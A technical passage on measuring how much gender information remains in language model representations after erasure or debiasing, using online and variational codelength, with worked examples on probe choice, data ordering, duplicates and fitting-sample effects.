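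The correction would greatly change the conclusion about coreference. The model trained with gender-swapped sentences had a reported compression of 1.50, which means its representations save a third of the bits. If the true figure is 1.04, they save only 4%, and the method removed nearly all the information about stereotypes that a linear probe could use.

Shuffled labels remain a better zero point for compression than a network with random weights, which shows how much a probe can extract without any training of the model. On the biographies, random RoBERTa had a gender compression of 5.61, higher than the fine-tuned model's 4.12. It had learned nothing about gender, but its output still depended on the gendered words in the text. On coreference, where the pronouns were masked and the probe faced new professions, random RoBERTa scored 0.83.

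*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* counts a layer as biased if its gender compression is clearly higher than in the same layer of an untrained network. A model could therefore reveal gender almost perfectly and still count as unbiased, as long as an untrained network revealed it too. This definition makes sense for studying what training adds, but not for an audit of erasure, where any remaining information matters.

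### Later comparisons

*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* also tested debiasing methods that change the language model before it is fine-tuned for a task. One of them, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), trains the model on text with altered gendered words. The paper applied CDA to BERT-large either during or after pretraining, and compared gender compression in the final layer with scores on three tests of biased behaviour.

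| Version of BERT-large | Gender compression | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | StereoSet (ideal 100) | DiFair (ideal 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.08 | 55.34 | 63.99 | 58.70 |
| CDA during pretraining | 11.98 | 53.82 | 70.59 | 84.26 |
| CDA afterwards | 20.34 | 56.87 | 69.14 | 84.56 |

The two debiased versions score almost identically on StereoSet and DiFair, but applying CDA during pretraining halved compression, while applying it afterwards reduced compression by only 12%. In the smaller BERT-base, extra dropout after pretraining slightly improved all three behavioural scores but raised compression from 23.47 to 24.63, so better behaviour was again a poor guide to how much gender information remained.

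The paper found that fine-tuning on professions substantially reduced gender compression, often to below the level of an untrained network. It suggests that much of the bias in fine-tuned models may come from the classification layer, which is consistent with the results of the frozen-encoder experiment by Orgad and colleagues.

Accuracy alone can reveal the same disconnect when the remaining information is strong. *How Far Can It Go?* (2023) tested three debiasing methods on large versions of BERT and ALBERT, and could still detect gender with 94% to 100% accuracy.

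Other work has used codelength to predict which features a model will rely on. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) compares the codelength of a spurious feature with that of the feature the model is supposed to learn. Across its sentiment tasks, the ratio between the two ranged from 0.19 to 5.64, and training favoured features that were easier to extract. *MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of document retrieval models, adds that a model may use gender as a shortcut if it is easy to extract, but only if the training data make that shortcut useful.

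A short code therefore indicates that a model or a later classifier could use the concept, but we need other evidence to show that it does. The most direct test would remove the concept from a fixed model's representations, leave its classifier unchanged and check whether the predictions change. Training-based debiasing can't provide that test, because it changes the representations, the classifier or both in ways that also affect what else the model has learned.

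## Sensitivity to the probe family and the amount of data

The measurements on debiased language models used linear probes, and those on scrubbed text representations used one small neural network. Different probes or a different number of labels could have changed the codelengths. The probe family limits how much information a code can use, and the number of labels determines how much of the resulting reduction in codelength is offset by the extra bits needed to learn the probe.

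### A trace that linear probes cannot use

Suppose a representation is a single number, normally distributed with mean 0 for both men and women. Its standard deviation is 1 for men and 2 for women, and the two classes are equally common. LEACE would leave this representation unchanged because the means already match.

The best linear probe under log loss assigns every example a probability of 50%, so it does not shorten the code. The probes in an actual online code do slightly worse because they fit noise, and on average half their guesses are right.

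A probe that also receives the square of the number can represent the true probabilities exactly, because the log-odds that a person is a woman are

$$\tfrac{3}{8}x^2 - \ln 2$$

This probe predicts "woman" when the number is more than 1.36 from zero. It correctly classifies 83% of the men and 50% of the women, or 66% of everyone. The mutual information is 0.134 bits per label, so an ideal code would save about 1,340 bits over 10,000 labels. By the earlier approximation, learning the two weights uses only about 13 of those bits.

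A linear classifier chosen for accuracy instead of log loss can still detect this trace. Guessing "woman" only for numbers above 1.36 is right 58% of the time, because large positive numbers mostly come from women. The theorem behind LEACE allows this because it covers only convex losses, and the error rate isn't convex. Linear codelength can therefore miss a trace that a well-placed linear threshold would find.

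A codelength close to that of the class-prior code means only that one family of probes found no information about the concept. For example, ConvNeXts learned easily from QLEACE images even though MLPs learned almost nothing from them.

### When the flexible probe is too expensive

A more flexible probe can represent more patterns, but it also adds to the codelength. Suppose the number from the example is one of 768 in the representation, and the other 767 are noise. A probe that uses the squares of all 768 numbers has 769 weights, including the constant. With 10,000 labels, learning these weights adds about 5,100 bits, while the trace saves 1,340. The code is therefore about 3,800 bits longer than the uniform code, even though the probe can represent the pattern perfectly. It would take about 44,000 labels for the two codes to be equally long.

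The problem is worse for a full quadratic probe, which has a weight for each number and for each product of two numbers, 296,065 in all. With so many more weights than labels, the approximation no longer applies, and the codelength depends heavily on how the experimenter constrains the probe.

### Two erasers can change places

As the dataset grows, the bits saved increase faster than the bits used on learning, so the ranking of two erasers can reverse. In this invented example, eraser A confines the representations to 68 dimensions and leaves 0.05 bits of information per label that a linear probe can use. Eraser B keeps all 768 dimensions and leaves 0.10 bits. The table gives the expected saving in bits, after subtracting the bits used on learning.

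| Labels | Eraser A | Eraser B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | −4,110 |
| 100,000 | 4,430 | 3,610 |
| 1,000,000 | 49,310 | 92,340 |

B leaves twice as much information about the concept as A, but the codelengths show this only above about 118,000 labels. With 10,000 labels, B looks much better than A because its code is longer than one that ignores the representations.

Whitney and colleagues made this argument about representations in general. In their theoretical example, each input is a string of random bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd or even. One representation is the label with some noise added, and the other is the raw string. A probe trained on the raw string can find the secret positions by solving linear equations once it has enough independent examples.

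Suppose, for illustration, that the noisy label is wrong 10% of the time and the strings are 100 bits long. The noisy label then needs about 0.47 bits per example, while the raw string needs about 100 bits in total. The noisy label has the shorter code up to about 213 examples, after which the raw string does.

Whitney and colleagues call the example concocted, but they found the same reversal in real data. They compared three representations of handwritten digits from MNIST: features from a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the raw pixels, and the eight numbers to which an autoencoder had compressed each image. The probe was a network with two hidden layers, and they averaged over eight resampled datasets at each size. The last two columns give the replacements for codelength that they propose, calculated with the larger dataset. (The published tables name no unit for the losses,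 but the rankings don't depend on it.)

| Representation | Codelength, 60 labels | Codelength, 31,936 labels | Surplus description length, target 0.1 | Labels needed to reach a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 features | 122.8 | 2,165 | 261 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 147.3 | 5,002 | 1,837 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder | 93.8 | 4,898 | more than 1,705 | more than 31,936 |

The autoencoder had the shortest code with 60 labels, but with 31,936 labels the CIFAR-10 features had a code less than half as long as the autoencoder's. The pixels also overtook the autoencoder in final loss on the larger dataset (0.10 versus 0.13), but the autoencoder's code was still slightly shorter because its loss had fallen faster at the start.

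The other experiment used ELMo and the part-of-speech task on which Voita and Titov found stable rankings. Layer 0 had the shortest code of the three layers with 461 labeled examples, but the longest with 474,838. So a ranking that is stable across probes and seeds can still depend on the amount of labeled data.

### Fixing the loss instead of the dataset

Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss $\varepsilon$ and measuring how hard it is to reach. Let $L(n)$ be the expected loss on new data of a probe trained on $n$ examples. Surplus description length adds up the loss above the target:

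$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \max\{0,\; L(n) - \varepsilon\}$$

Sample complexity is the smallest $n$ for which $L(n) \le \varepsilon$. If the loss keeps falling as the training set grows, adding labels after the probe reaches the target loss $\varepsilon$ changes neither measure. If the probe never reaches the target, the experimenter can report only a lower bound, as in the autoencoder's row. With 60 labels, none of the three representations reached the target, so these measures would not have shown which was best.

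Donoway and colleagues object that surplus description length assumes an effectively unlimited supply of data and a known best loss. Setting a target loss removes the need to know the best loss. The data problem remains for a thoroughly erased concept, because the probe's loss never reaches a target below the loss of the class-prior code, so the summed excess loss grows without limit.

Sample complexity is the more useful of the two for an audit of erasure, since it estimates how many labels an attacker would need. In the earlier invented example with 10,000 labels, a probe needs no more than 10 examples to reach a target of 0.97 bits before erasure, and between 2,500 and 5,000 after it. If a probe never reached the target, the auditor could report that it needed more than 5,000 examples, which is a weaker claim than saying the concept is gone.

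The target loss has to be lower than that of the class-prior code, or a probe could reach it without the representations. It also can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains given the representation, because no amount of data brings the loss below that level. Both measures still depend on the probe. Whitney and colleagues suggest combining several learning algorithms, either by switching between them or by giving each a prior weight.

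### The case for the strongest probe

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* recommends restrained probes, so that a high score reflects the representation and not what the probe has memorised. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* instead recommends the best probe available, however complex, when the aim is to estimate mutual information. A probe's log loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, there is no difference between a representation encoding a property and a probe learning to predict it.

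This is the right advice for someone trying to prove that an eraser failed, because any codelength saving too large to be chance is evidence of a leak, however elaborate the probe.

But the strongest available probe may still be far from ideal. The same paper compared BERT's representations with fastText vectors, which give a word the same vector wherever it appears, on part-of-speech tagging in 11 languages. For each estimate, it trained 50 networks with different settings and kept the best. BERT should contain at least as much information as fastText, because its vector for a word in a sentence also identifies the word. Yet the estimated information was lower for BERT in six of the languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty per word remained with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. The paper attributes these impossible results to finite training sets.

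It also shows why mutual information is an awkward goal. If BERT gives every sentence distinct vectors, then ignoring limits on numerical precision, the vectors contain exactly as much information as the sentence. Likewise, if an eraser leaves every biography with a distinct vector, someone could in principle match each vector to its text and read the pronouns. Such an eraser would remove no information, even if no practical probe could predict gender.

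Most erasers therefore change how easily a probe can extract the concept, and the paper recommends that future work define this ease more rigorously. Voita and Titov had treated it as worth measuring, because codelength includes the effort of learning as well as the final quality. An attacker with 500 labels and a laptop is limited by that effort rather than by mutual information.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity is a sensible goal alone. If only simple probes count, a vector that only identifies the word appears to contain more grammar than BERT, which they call nonsensical. Pursuing accuracy alone turns probing into ordinary engineering for the best score on a task. They propose plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes and keeping those that no other probe beats on both. They also summarise each plot with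 one number but advise against reporting that number alone.

The equivalent for erasure would be to plot the codelength of the labels given each probe against the codelength of the probe itself. An eraser has removed usable information if it raises the label codelength at every level of probe complexity, but has mostly made the information harder to extract if the increase appears only for simple probes.

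### Combining probes for a few bits

The experimenter doesn't have to choose one probe family in advance. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* explains that a family of models determines a code only once it is turned into a single distribution over the labels. A mixture is a simple way to do this, and the extra codelength it adds has a known upper bound.

Let $P_0$ and $Q$ be the probabilities that the class-prior code and a probe's online code give to the whole sequence of labels, and let $L_0$ and $L_Q$ be their codelengths. Half the sum of $P_0$ and $Q$ is at least half of the larger one, so

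$$-\log_2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}P_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}Q\right) \;\le\; 1 + \min(L_0, L_Q)$$

The mixture is at most 1 bit longer than the better of the two codes, however many labels there are. For an equal mixture over $M$ probe families, the sum of their probabilities is at least its largest term, so

$$-\log_2\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} Q_m\right) \;\le\; \log_2 M + \min_m L_m$$

Suppose the class-prior code takes 10,000 bits, a linear probe 10,150, a quadratic probe 9,300 and an MLP 10,600. An equal mixture of all four takes 9,302 bits, which the experimenter can calculate from the four totals without retraining the probes. A sender could also use the mixture label by label, weighting each code by how well it predicted the earlier labels. The weights must change in this way to guarantee that the mixture takes at most 2 bits more than the best of the four codes. If a sender instead averaged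 the predictions of two codes equally for every label, the guarantee would be only that the result is at most 1 bit per label longer than the better code.

Mixing with the class-prior code would also expose calculation errors. A correct total couldn't exceed the class-prior code by more than 1 bit, so the totals of nearly 2 bits per label reported for AdS and FaRM would have been obviously wrong.

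For each representation, *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) similarly selects the probe specification with the highest evidence, which is the probability of the labels averaged over the prior for the probe's weights. The negative base-2 logarithm of the evidence is a codelength, so this selects the shortest code. The paper says the set of candidate probes should include both simple and complex ones, and that relying on one configuration might mislead. To make the result a valid code, the experimenter should add the $\log_2 M$ bits needed to identify which of the $M$ candidates was chosen.

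A mixture can't help detect a trace that every family misses, and its codelength still includes the extra bits the best probe needed while it was learning. In the earlier invented example, a mixture would lengthen the probe's code from 9,822 bits to 9,823. Switching from the uniform code to the probe partway through gave about 9,753 bits, because it avoided using the probe on the early blocks where it did worst.

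### Restraining the probe with past labels only

Regularisation, early stopping and calibration reduce the bits lost to learning, but their settings must not depend on labels that the sender hasn't transmitted. For example, the sender can set aside a fifth of the labels already sent, use them to choose the penalty on large weights and the stopping point, and then encode the next block. The receiver has the same labels and can make the same choices.

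Alternatively, the experimenter can run every setting through the whole dataset and mix the resulting codes. Mixing eight penalty strengths would add at most 3 bits to the best setting's codelength. Blier and Ollivier shortened their image codes even when they switched only between copies of the same network that had stopped training at different times. But Whitney and colleagues found that early stopping made no difference on small MNIST training sets.

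Calibrating an overconfident probe can recover a signal that would stay hidden if the probe were only mixed with the class-prior code. The overconfident probe described earlier is right 61% of the time but gives its guesses a probability of 96%. With balanced classes, mixing it with the class-prior code brings the total down to 1 bit per label, which looks like complete erasure. Scaling its confidence down to 61% instead saves about 350 bits over 10,000 labels, and learning the scale uses about 7 of those bits.

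### A ladder of probe families

You can learn more about an eraser from the pattern of savings across probe families than from any one codelength. A practical sequence, from least to most flexible, is a linear probe, a quadratic or kernel probe, and an MLP. Voita and Titov's ten settings all used MLPs. The table applies when each saving is measured against the class-prior code and is too large to be due to chance.

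| Linear | Quadratic or kernel | MLP | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves | Saves | Saves | The class means still differ, at least among the people tested |
| None | Saves | Saves | The means match but the variances or covariances differ, as one would expect after LEACE |
| None | None | Saves | The trace is in more complicated patterns, which the eraser may have missed or created |
| Saves or none | Saves | None | The MLP needs more bits to learn the trace than it can save |
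| None | None | None | The trace is absent, too weak for this many labels, or beyond all three families |

A quadratic probe can represent everything a linear probe can, so its usable information is never lower, but its codelength may be longer. Kernel probes and MLPs can't be ordered this way, as the support vector machine that missed gender after INLP showed. It therefore makes sense to include both.

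To tell whether an eraser missed a complicated pattern or created it, the experimenter needs to run the same series of probes on the original representations. If the MLP saves more bits after erasure than before, the eraser may have added information about the concept or made the concept easier to learn. An eraser that didn't use each example's label can only have made it easier to learn.

The middle rung, the quadratic probe, is hard to use in 768 dimensions because it has 296,065 weights. One can use only the squares, which would be enough for the variance example, or reduce the representation to a few dozen directions and include all the products among them. The directions must be chosen without the labels or with labels from earlier blocks. With 30 directions, a full quadratic probe has 496 weights. Either shortcut may discard the trace, so failure to find it on this rung is weaker evidence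 than success.

More labels make the pattern easier to interpret. If the MLP's codelength is above the class-prior code but its loss falls steadily from block to block, the conclusion in the last row of the table is premature because the probe is still learning. A larger dataset might move the result to the third row.

### The prior and the approximation in variational coding

The variational code depends on the probe family in the same way, and also on the prior over the probe's weights. In the earlier example, a weight with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 took 3.3 bits under a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1. If the prior's standard deviation is 10, it takes 5.9 bits. Over 769 such weights, the difference is about 2,000 bits, which is more than the 1,340 bits that could be saved in the variance example.

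Pimentel and colleagues regard the codelength's dependence on the prior as a fundamental problem, because an experimenter can always "hack" the prior to favour certain probes. Someone who suspected a particular leak could choose a prior centred on the weights that detect it, and those weights would then add almost nothing to the codelength. A prior tightly concentrated around zero could hide the same leak.

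Blier and Ollivier got similar results with several normal priors, but they chose the final standard deviation, 0.05, because it gave the best compression. That choice uses the labels, but it adds little to the codelength if the experimenter lists the candidates beforehand. Choosing the best of four, for example, adds 2 bits.

The second source of error is the variational approximation. Blier and Ollivier treated their networks' weights as independent, which makes the code longer than the exact Bayesian one when the weights are dependent in the true posterior. Erasure can create this dependence. Suppose two independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, have weights that the data determine to within about 0.1, under a prior with a standard deviation of 1. An eraser then removes the difference between the features, leaving their average in both positions. The data now determine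 only the sum of the two weights, and the independent approximation adds about 2.3 bits to the codelength.

Removing a single direction has little effect, but INLP removed up to 300 from the biographies. If the remaining directions are spread evenly across 768 coordinates and the other assumptions stay the same, the approximation adds about 730 bits to the codelength. This increase would look like successful erasure, although it has nothing to do with gender.

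Variational coding may also favour probes that are too simple. The network with the shortest variational code for CIFAR-10 classified less than 67% of new images correctly, compared with 93% for the network with the shortest online code. A variational code could therefore leave out a faint trace of a concept.

The studies of erased and debiased representations described earlier used online coding wherever they specified a code. The variational results came from unedited models, including the ELMo layers that Voita and Titov probed and the *PolyPythias* language models, so they don't directly show how the variational code behaves after erasure. Anyone who applies it to erased representations should fix one prior in advance, use it both before and after erasure, and repeat both measurements with shuffled labels.

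## Sensitivity to data order, block schedule and the eraser's fitting data

An online codelength depends on the order of the examples and how they are divided into blocks, even when the probe family and the number of labels are fixed. Fitting the eraser on the same people whose labels are then coded makes erasure look more thorough than it is.

### Codes that ignore the order

The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator codes a sequence of 0s and 1s without using any representations. If $n_1$ of the first $n$ symbols were 1s, it assigns probability $(n_1 + \tfrac{1}{2})/(n + 1)$ to the next symbol being a 1. The table shows how many bits it uses for two orderings of the same four symbols.

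| Sequence | Symbol 1 | Symbol 2 | Symbol 3 | Symbol 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 3.00 | 4.68 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 4.68 |

The individual symbols take different numbers of bits, but the totals are the same. *Vouw* (2019), a method for finding patterns in grids of data, updates its probabilities by the same rule, starting each count at 0.5. *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists* (2019) points out that the order of the class labels doesn't affect the length of such a code. *Mint* (2020), another pattern-mining method, gives a formula that contains only the counts. For $K$ classes with counts $n_k$ that add up to $n$, and a starting count of $\varepsilon$ for each class, it is

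$$L = \log_2 \frac{\Gamma(n + \varepsilon K)}{\Gamma(\varepsilon K)} - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log_2 \frac{\Gamma(n_k + \varepsilon)}{\Gamma(\varepsilon)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

An exact Bayesian code for labels given representations has the same property. It averages over all possible probe weights, using the prior $\alpha$:

$$P(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = \int \alpha(\theta) \prod_{j=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_j \mid x_j)\, d\theta$$

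Rearranging the pairs only rearranges the factors in the product, so every ordering has the same codelength.

Gradient descent produces one set of weights rather than averaging over all probes, so the codelength depends on the order of the labels. Donoway and colleagues state that random shuffling makes the online codelength vary without changing its expected value.

Coding in blocks makes the codelength depend on the order of the data, even with the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. If the sender uses the uniform code for the first two symbols, updates the estimate once, and keeps it fixed for the other two, the sequence 1, 1, 1, 0 takes 4.85 bits and 0, 1, 1, 1 takes 4.00. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021), which uses codelength to study datasets, describes the block code as an upper bound on the code that retrains after every label. This is usually true, because each probe in the block code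 has trained on fewer labels, but it can fail for a particular sequence. Here, the block code takes fewer bits for 0, 1, 1, 1 than the code that retrains after every label.

A probe's predictions can depend on the order of the data and still compress it nearly as well as a Bayesian code. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) separates whether reordering the data changes each prediction from how many more bits a predictor needs than a Bayesian reference. When the reference describes the data correctly, the expected number of extra bits is the sum of the KL divergences between their predictions.

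The excess can be larger when the model is wrong. In *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates*, Grünwald and Kotłowski (2010) proved for simple one-parameter models that if the data come from outside the model, a code that plugs in a single estimate can need more than the usual ½ log2 n extra bits, while a Bayesian code does not. Slightly modifying the estimate restores the usual rate. Their proof doesn't cover neural probes, but a probe on an erased representation is often the wrong model for whatever remains, so the earlier estimates of the extra bits due to learning may be too low.

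Variational coding has no blocks, but its codelength can vary between seeds because training starts from random weights and usually visits the examples in a random order. With a proper prior, no run can give a shorter code than the exact Bayesian code, so it is legitimate to keep the shortest of several variational runs, unlike the shortest of several online orderings.

### What a random order changes

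When the experimenter trains every probe from scratch on shuffled batches, the codelength depends on how the examples are divided into blocks but not on their order within a block. Under the doubling schedule, the choice of examples for the last half matters most because that half is heavily weighted.

When examples are independent, luck in this division has a moderate effect. If the final probe is right 62% of the time and assigns each guess a probability of 62%, it saves about 210 bits on average on 5,000 balanced labels, with a standard deviation of about 24 bits across samples of people.

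The early blocks are much less stable for their size. With 10,000 labels, the first probe trains on ten people, and if 10% of people belong to a minority class, there is a 35% chance that the ten include nobody from that class. A probe trained without any examples of a class may give it a probability of 0.001, and each label from that class then takes about 10 bits. The problem is worse with many classes. In the smallest of Voita and Titov's datasets, there are 19 possible relations but only about seven examples in the first block, so most relations are missing from the first probe's training data.

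*Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* reports an experiment in which such an early difference lasted to the end of the data. Each image contained superimposed red, green and blue handwritten digits, and the label was always the red digit. Networks that received only the red channel did about as well on held-out images as networks that received all three. But over roughly the first 2,000 of 100,000 examples, the irrelevant green and blue channels added hundreds of nats to the code. At the end, the red-only network's code was still about 300 nats, or 430 bits, shorter. If an eraser shortens a code by removing irrelevant directions, the later blocks may likewise show little difference.

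### How often to retrain

For most probes, retraining after every label takes too much computation. According to *Rissanen Data Analysis*, the computation grows with the square of the number of labels if training time is proportional to the size of the training set. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* uses blocks that grow exponentially because loss tends to fall linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data.

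The doubling schedule is cheap but wasteful for faint signals. A standard approximation for large samples gives the bits that a linear probe with 769 weights uses on learning between the 5,000th and the 10,000th label:

| Schedule for the last 5,000 labels | Bits used on learning |
|---|---|
| One block, coded by the probe trained on the first 5,000 | 555 |
| Four growing blocks | 420 |
| Retraining after every label | 385 |

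A doubling schedule adds about 170 bits compared with constant retraining, nearly as much as the 178 bits saved in the invented example of an erased representation. Three extra probes would recover most of the 170 bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* uses a finer schedule, with up to 40 blocks. Its first block on CIFAR-100 has 250 of the 50,000 images. With 40 blocks, each later boundary is about 15% further along than the one before, so the last block contains about 13% of the labels, compared with half under doubling.

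*Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* compared three ways of retraining a network: starting from scratch for each block, continuing from the previous weights, and learning from each small batch as it arrives while repeatedly revisiting old examples, which the paper calls replay. It tried 250 combinations of settings for each method (100 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs), covering about a hundredfold range of computation. Replay gave the shortest codes at most budgets. Training from scratch did so only on CIFAR-100 with a very large budget.

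| Dataset | Earlier block code (thousands of nats) | Replay code (thousands of nats) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.4 | 22.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3,320 | 2,210 |

Part of the improvement over earlier work comes from refinements other than replay. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, replay without the paper's other refinements gave a codelength of 32,400 nats, slightly more than the earlier block code. Changing only the convolutional layers reduced this to 26,400, and all the refinements together reduced it to 23,300. Using different training recipes for the original and erased representations could therefore produce a large difference in codelength even if nothing had been erased.

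On CIFAR-100, networks that continued training from their old weights predicted new labels worse than networks trained from scratch on the same data. The paper suggests this may be due to a known problem with such warm starts, in which early training leaves a network less able to learn from later examples. Warm starts also let the earliest examples influence every later probe, which could make the result more sensitive to data order. Small probes train quickly, so starting from scratch at each block is a sensible default for measuring erasure.

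### Sorted, grouped and duplicated data

Sorting a file by class can make its codelength much longer or much shorter than the uniform code, even if the representations are random numbers. Suppose 5,000 men come before 5,000 women. Every probe in the doubling schedule trains only on men, so the first half takes very few bits. If the last probe gives "woman" a probability of 0.001, the second half takes about 50,000 bits, five times the uniform code for the whole file. A code that instead gave each label a 99.9% chance of matching the previous one would need only about 25 bits for the whole file.

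Sorting by source or date is less obvious but causes a similar problem. If the first half of a dataset comes from one social media site and the second half from another, the last block tests whether a probe trained on the first site works on the second. That can be useful to know, but it doesn't measure how much of the concept remains.

*Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* used 37 million photographs in chronological order, labelled by location. Revisiting mostly recent photographs gave much shorter codes, while on shuffled datasets it was best to revisit old and new examples almost equally. The order of the photographs therefore helped to predict the labels. After erasure, a shorter code could likewise come from the order of the examples instead of the representations, so the experimenter should shuffle the examples first.

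Shuffling individual rows creates a new problem when the same person appears several times. If someone wrote 20 tweets, a flexible probe can learn to recognise the author from the early ones and use the author's gender to predict the remaining labels. This saves bits without teaching the probe anything that would help with a new author. Shuffling people instead of rows and keeping each person's rows in one block prevents this.

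The evidence still has to be counted by person, because all of a person's rows have the same label. Suppose 500 people each have 20 rows, and the code saves 178 bits over the 10,000 labels. Only 500 of those labels are independent, and averaging each person's log loss over their 20 rows reduces the saving to 8.9 bits. If the labels were unrelated to the features, a saving that large would occur by chance at most about once in 480 tries, which is far weaker evidence than 178 bits would suggest.

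Near-duplicates between people have the same effect as repeated authors. In a hypothetical extreme case, a dataset contains 5,000 biographies, each copied once, and the representations contain no general information about gender. Under the doubling schedule, a random shuffle puts the two copies in different blocks two thirds of the time. A perfect memoriser would save about 3,300 bits and reach a compression of 1.5.

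An ordinary accuracy test would be even more misleading. If the experimenter held out a random 10% of the rows, 90% of those held-out rows would have a copy in the training data, and the memoriser would score about 95%. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* makes this argument in favour of online coding, since a model has to predict the first copy before it can memorise it. But it goes too far in calling contamination "no problem" for description length, because later copies still shorten the code.

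This saving can be large in real data. The online code compressed Voita and Titov's random tags almost 17-fold at ELMo's layer 0. Some of that compression came from unequal tag frequencies, and the rest from words that had appeared in an earlier block.

Removing near-duplicates before coding is the safest remedy. If groups must stay in the data, the shuffled-label control should move labels between whole people or groups, not between rows, so that it contains the same opportunities for memorising as the real data.

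### Fitting and coding on the same people

An eraser can make a linear probe do worse than chance simply because the experimenter fitted it to the labels that are being coded. Suppose four people have one-number representations after LEACE:

| Person | Gender | Erased value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Man | 1 |
| B | Woman | −1 |
| C | Man | −1 |
| D | Woman | 1 |

Both classes have a mean of 0, as LEACE requires. But a probe trained on A and B learns that positive numbers mean "man", and gets C and D wrong.

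The same reversal happens in large samples. Let $z_i$ be 1 for women and −1 for men, with equal numbers of each, and let $x_i$ be the erased representations, shifted so that their overall mean is zero. LEACE makes the covariance between $z$ and $x$ exactly zero in the sample on which the experimenter fits it, so

$$\sum_{i \le n/2} z_i x_i \;=\; -\sum_{i > n/2} z_i x_i$$

Any direction that happens to indicate women in the first half must indicate men equally strongly in the second. If each half contains equal numbers of men and women, these sums are proportional to the covariances within the halves; otherwise there is a small correction.

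LEACE's own theorem shows what this does to the code. Within the fitting sample, no linear probe can average less than 1 bit per label, because the class means are equal there. Let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ be a probe's average losses on the two halves. Then

$$\frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2}{2} \ge 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ell_2 - 1 \ge 1 - \ell_1$$

Whatever a linear probe saves on the half it trained on, it must lose at least as much on the half it codes.

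Fitting the eraser on the same data used to measure codelength can increase the codelength substantially. For example, a linear probe could be fully trained without regularisation on 5,000 people, using 768-dimensional representations that contain no information about gender. By the large-sample approximation, coding the genders of 5,000 new people with this probe would take about 550 bits more than with the uniform code. If the experimenter had fitted LEACE on all 10,000 people, the excess would be about 830 bits. The extra 280 bits would make the erasure look more thorough. Early stopping or a penalty on large weights would reduce the effect.

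Reversing the probe's predictions would instead save about 280 bits. This saving exists only because the eraser made the two halves cancel, so it would not help predict the gender of new people. For the same reason, the no-hypercompression inequality doesn't apply to labels used to fit the eraser.

Experimenters should fit the eraser on one group of people and measure the codelength on another. This reveals a leak that doesn't show up in the fitting sample. LEACE estimates which direction to remove, and the estimate is never perfect. If gender was strongly encoded in 768 dimensions and LEACE was fitted on 10,000 people, an ideal linear probe could still save roughly 0.055 bits per label on new people, enough to guess gender correctly about 61% of the time. Fitting on 100,000 people would cut the leak to about a tenth. Detecting the leak takes many labels, because with 10,000 labels, learning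 the probe's 769 weights uses more bits than the leak would save.

Other erasers can have the same problem. QLEACE equalises the means and covariances in its fitting sample, so the argument extends to quadratic probes. INLP should produce a similar effect, without the exact cancellation, because it removes directions until linear classifiers fail. Nonlinear probes may also be affected, insofar as they rely on the same accidental linear patterns.

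### Using the same orderings before and after erasure

A paired comparison uses the same orderings for the original and the erased representations, so that luck in the order affects both. It has four steps:

1. Remove near-duplicates, then divide the people into one group for fitting the eraser and another for coding.
2. Choose the probe family, the block schedule and a list of random seeds before looking at any codelengths. Use the seeds to generate, say, 20 orderings of the people in the coding group.
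3. For each ordering, compute the online codelength of the original and the erased representations with the same probe seed and the same rules for choosing settings. Repeat both with shuffled labels.
4. Subtract one codelength from the other within each ordering, and report the average difference and its spread.

The invented results below are for a concept that was already faint before erasure, with 10,000 balanced labels.

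| Ordering | Bits before erasure | Bits after erasure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,702 | 9,822 | 120 |
| 2 | 9,761 | 9,889 | 128 |
| 3 | 9,660 | 9,774 | 114 |
| 4 | 9,719 | 9,846 | 127 |
| 5 | 9,683 | 9,794 | 111 |
| **Average** | **9,705** | **9,825** | **120** |
| **Standard deviation** | **38** | **45** | **8** |

The difference in codelength before and after erasure is between 111 and 128 bits when both measurements use the same ordering, but could have been anywhere from 13 to 229 bits if they had used different ones. Using the same ordering helps this much only if the same orderings give long codelengths for both representations, which the experimenter can check in the table. If the eraser changes the number of dimensions, the two probes can't start from identical weights, but they can still use the same data order and blocks.

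The cost is modest. With the doubling schedule, 20 orderings of two representations take about as much work as training 40 ordinary probes.

Donoway and colleagues suggest measuring a result's uncertainty by its variation across datasets or across random orderings of one dataset. These measure different things: the Krichevsky–Trofimov codelength is the same for every ordering of a sample but varies between samples of people. The spread in the table therefore shows only how much the order matters. Measuring how much the result would change with new people requires new samples or random subsets of the coding group. Bootstrapping, which draws people with replacement, would put copies of the same person in different blocks and let the probe memorise them.

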